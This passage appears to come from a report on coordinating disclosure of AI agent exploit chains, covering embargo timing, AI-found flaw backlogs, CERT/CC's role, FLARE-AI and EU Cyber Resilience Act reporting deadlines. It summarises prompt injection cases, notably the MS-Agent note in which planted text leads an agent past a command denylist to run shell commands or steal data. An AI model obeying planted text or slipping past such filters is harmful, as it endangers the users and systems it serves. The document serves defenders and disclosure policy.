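In the calculation, a vendor that refuses to fix its stage has a fix date of "never," which matters only if no other vendor is going to close a stage. In the example, the finder still has a good reason to wait until day 90 even if the forum's owner refuses to change anything. If every stage would stay open, a longer embargo protects users only until attackers find the chain themselves. In that case, the finder could publish with advice that users can follow, such as giving the agent a narrower token. FIRST says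 that a vendor should explain publicly why it hasn't fixed a flaw, and the finder can ask for that explanation before publishing.

The AI evaluator Transluce gives developers advance notice of security vulnerabilities. Its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* normally counts a flaw as a security vulnerability only if a specific and feasible technical fix exists, and it puts most problems with a model's behaviour in a separate category. By that test, the preview setting deserves an embargo, but the model's general tendency to follow planted text probably doesn't.

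### Does AI-assisted discovery make embargoes pointless?

An embargo is useful only while attackers don't know about the flaw. On 28 April 2026 Jeremy Stanley, who works on several open-source projects, asked the oss-security mailing list whether it was still safe to assume they don't. *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Walton, 2026) quotes his message. Stanley described an endless flood of reports from people who use language models to search for flaws, and said he was tempted to treat any flaw found that way as "trivially discoverable by others" and to stop handling such flaws under embargo.

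Stanley was also worried that companies might train their models on users' conversations, making a flaw that one person had discussed easier for the next person to find. He therefore thought developers shouldn't use a language model to write a fix for a secret flaw. Walton pointed to Anthropic's advice that models can help sort reports, remove duplicates and draft fixes. If Stanley is right that training could expose flaws, developers would have to give up some of the time models save them to keep a flaw secret.

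*Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (ROI AI, 2026) quotes and answers a message in which Jacob Bachmeyer gives the main argument for dropping embargoes. He wrote that secrecy takes work and can delay the fix. If somebody else finds the flaw with the same tool, they will send a duplicate report if they mean well, or start using the flaw if they are an attacker. He thought duplicate reports could be a signal to end the embargo and work faster.

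He was responding to ROI AI, which had written from a sales address that public reports put maintainers under time pressure and help attackers. ROI AI answered that publishing reports was careless and gave attackers a roadmap. Bachmeyer suspected that he was arguing with a machine promoting a product, but the objection is still reasonable. Alan Coopersmith of Oracle, whose message ROI AI also quotes, wrote that maintainers of the Linux kernel and of three DNS programs seemed to agree with Stanley.

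Whether an embargo is worthwhile depends on how often attackers find the same flaw, which nobody in these messages measured. If attackers have a 10% chance each month of finding a chain on their own, the chance over a 90-day embargo is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%, so the secret will probably last. At 50% a month, it is about 88%. But publishing on the first day reveals the chain to every attacker at once, so even an embargo that is likely to fail can be better if users have no way to protect themselves. If they can protect themselves by switching off a setting, the case for telling them early is much stronger.

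People do discover agent flaws independently. Others had reported the STDIO problem in five products independently of OX Security, and Guan and Meged separately stole secrets from agents on GitHub Actions. But a tool that reads one project's code might not find a chain that runs through several companies' private systems. Stanley's assumption is probably safer for a bug in a single library than for a chain like the example, at least until attackers routinely use agents to test products in combination.

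The number of reports also affects the date, because busy maintainers take longer to fix flaws. Anthropic has reported many AI-found flaws to open-source projects since it started Project Glasswing in April 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026), the company's public ledger on 2 November had 5,087 entries marked as disclosed and 217 marked as fixed, a ratio of about 23 to 1. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) adds that Anthropic had recorded nearly 12,000 new findings since September but only 15 new fixes.

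Comparing the 217 fixes with all 37,966 findings would be unfair, because outside reviewers had checked only 6,376 of the findings, of which they confirmed 94%. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, concludes that VulnCheck's criticism is partly right and partly based on a misreading of Anthropic's figures. He also points out that the ledger leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco fix in their own software. VulnCheck counts about 1,654 duplicates, but some may be flaws that Anthropic's own model found twice, so the count doesn't show how often independent parties find the same flaw.

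Checking reports also takes time. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) says that the company's capacity for human review is the bottleneck. Maintainers who receive unchecked reports must check them themselves. According to VulnCheck, the maintainers of curl, a widely used data transfer program, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's new scanning service.

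Because of the backlog, a finder with an agent exploit chain has reason to look for a stage that a well-staffed company can fix. If the only promised fix depends on a volunteer with hundreds of reports waiting, a publication date 90 days away may be unrealistic.

### What a coordinator does

A coordinator can take over contacting vendors and negotiating dates. CERT/CC has done this work since 1988, according to its *CVD Guide*. A coordinator can pass a report to vendors the finder doesn't know, and FIRST notes that it can also warn defenders and publish its own advisory alongside those of the vendors. If several coordinators are involved, FIRST recommends that they choose one to lead.

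A finder starts by filling in CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Reporting Form*, which asks for the product, its version, the conditions for an attack and, if possible, a demonstration. The finder can use a pseudonym. CERT/CC gives the finder's contact details to vendors unless the finder asks it not to, but keeps one comments box private. The form lets a finder describe several vulnerabilities together if they affect the same product. This is awkward for a chain that crosses products, so it seems sensible to name the product at the centre and list the others in the description.

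CERT/CC runs its cases on a platform called VINCE (Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment). It opens a case and invites the vendors that may be affected to log in, so that they can all work in the same place. The invitations contain little detail. *New Case Available* (2023), which CERT/CC sent to a LibrePlanet mailing list, says only that a vulnerability may affect the recipients' products and that they need an account to see more. Such a message can go to a public mailing list without revealing the flaw.

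A shared case is convenient when every vendor has the same bug, but with an exploit chain it could show each vendor the others' weaknesses. A finder who has sent each company only its own link in the chain should therefore ask CERT/CC, before submitting the report, how much each vendor will see.

The finder also has to choose the right portal. CISA, which sponsors CERT/CC, scheduled its own platform, VINCE-NT, for 17 September 2026. From 17 November, anyone who wants CISA to act on a report has to submit it through VINCE-NT. Finders can still send reports to CERT/CC through the older VINCE.

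CERT/CC publishes its results as vulnerability notes, which can cover more than one flaw or vendor. One note, published in October 2026, covers how six suppliers and projects, including Apple and OpenSSL, check security certificates. CERT/CC's *CrewAI contains multiple vulnerabilities including SSRF, RCE and local file read* (2026) describes four flaws in a set of tools for building agents and explains how an attacker could chain them through prompt injection. A similar note could describe a whole chain across several vendors, which a CVE record has no proper field for.

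### CERT/CC's note on MS-Agent

A coordinator can't make a vendor answer or write a fix. CERT/CC ran into that limit with MS-Agent, ModelScope's framework for building agents that carry out tasks on their own. Itamar Yochpaz reported that an attacker could use planted text to make such an agent run commands on the computer it was working on.

The MS-Agent framework has a tool for running shell commands, with a filter that rejects a list of dangerous ones. CERT/CC's *MS-Agent does not properly sanitize commands sent to its shell tool* (2026) explains that an attacker could get past the filter by writing a command differently. An agent that was only supposed to summarise a document could then change system files or steal data.

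CERT/CC notified ModelScope on 15 January 2026. It published its note on CVE-2026-2256 on 2 March, 46 days later. By then ModelScope had sent it neither a patch nor a statement, and the note lists the vendor's status as "Unknown."

When the only company that can repair a product doesn't reply, as with MS-Agent, a coordinator can do little more than give users advice they can follow without the vendor's help. CERT/CC told users to run MS-Agent only on content they trust or have checked, isolate it from the rest of the computer, and give it as few permissions as possible. It also recommended replacing the list of banned commands with a list of permitted ones.

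A coordinator has more options when a chain spans several vendors. If ModelScope's framework had been one part of a longer chain, CERT/CC could have asked the owner of another stage for a fix. It could also have published each company's reply in its notes, which have a space for vendor statements. A vendor that refuses in private may be more careful about its reasons if they will be published beside the other companies' replies.

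### A centre for AI flaw reports

*General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025), a March 2025 paper by 34 authors, proposes a coordinator specifically for AI. Finders would send a standard report to a Disclosure Coordination Center, which would pass it on to everyone who might need it, including model developers, app makers, hosting services and government agencies. The public would learn of the flaw after a delay. For sensitive flaws, the centre would set the length of the delay and help with requests for more time.

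Longpre and Appel gave two reasons why AI needs this. A flaw in one model often affects others, and outsiders can't easily tell which products contain a particular model. The second problem also arises with agent exploit chains, since a finder may not know whose model a chat assistant runs on.

The proposal has led to software, but not yet to a centre of that kind. On 1 July 2026, Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) released FLARE-AI in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*. This online form turns a finder's answers into a machine-readable report. It has six required fields and suggests recipients based on the answers, and the finder chooses which of them should get the report. Zhu and colleagues estimate that without such a tool, filling in the forms for a dozen organisations could take a day or more.

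The 2026 version was a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations. It connects to VINCE, among other systems, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*. Staff at CERT/CC and a related AI response team review incoming reports, arrange disclosure with the affected companies if they think it is needed, and can issue CVE IDs. The software therefore helps send reports to the right organisations, but people at an existing coordinator still have to negotiate a publication date.

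The form would suit a weakness shared by many models better than a chain, because the owners of a chain's parts need different evidence. A finder could still use it to write a separate report for each owner. It may also prompt finders to include details that other forms leave out. In the survey behind *FLARE-AI*, most of the 12 reporting systems asked only for a model's name or left the rest to an open text box. Developers said they also needed to know the version and whether the finder had used the model directly or inside a product such as Cursor.

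The Linux Foundation has been planning a coordinator with a narrower scope. Infosecurity Magazine's *Linux Foundation's Akrites to Go Live in September* describes Akrites, a project to bring AI-assisted reports to open-source maintainers, with a platform based on VINCE. Akrites could help a finder reach the volunteer who maintains an MCP server, but a chat platform or a commercial AI client would be outside its stated mission.

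### Reporting deadlines under the EU Cyber Resilience Act

Attackers may start using a chain before the embargo ends. Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report such attacks to the authorities. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, a manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that someone is actively exploiting a vulnerability in its product, and a full notification within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix or other corrective measure becoming available.

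In the invented example, suppose the maker of the AI client learns on day 40 that criminals are using the chain. If the Act covers its product, the maker has to send the warning by day 41 and the notification by day 43. If its own fix is ready on day 90, the final report is due by day 104.

Manufacturers file these reports on a platform run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Markovic (2026), in *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities*, confirmed in September that the platform was working. Each report goes to ENISA and to a national response team, which passes it to the teams in other countries where the product is available. ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026) says the team that receives the report may delay sharing it in exceptional circumstances.

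The reporting duty doesn't force a manufacturer to publish the details, so the embargo can continue, although more people will know about the flaw. A researcher's private demonstration doesn't start the reporting deadline, because the duty covers flaws that a malicious actor is using and severe security incidents. The harder problem in a chain is deciding whose product has the vulnerability. A company that believes its link works as designed may conclude that it has nothing to report, even while criminals are using it.

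The Act also has a duty that resembles coordination between vendors. Under Article 13(6) of the text adopted in 2024, a manufacturer that finds a vulnerability in a component of its product must tell whoever makes or maintains the component and share any fix it has written. This duty applies from 11 December 2027, not from September 2026. It would help when a code editor's maker finds a flaw in a library that the editor includes, but probably not when the flaw is in an MCP server that a customer connects, because the server isn't a component of the editor.

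Whether the Act covers a hosted agent depends on how the company supplies it. The law applies to "products with digital elements," which include apps and computer programmes, according to The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026). The 2024 definition also includes remote processing that the manufacturer provides and the product needs to work. A desktop AI client therefore seems to be covered, along with its maker's servers, but an agent that customers use only through a website may not be. If a chain ran through both, one company could have 24 hours to report an attack while the other might have no duty under the Act to report it.
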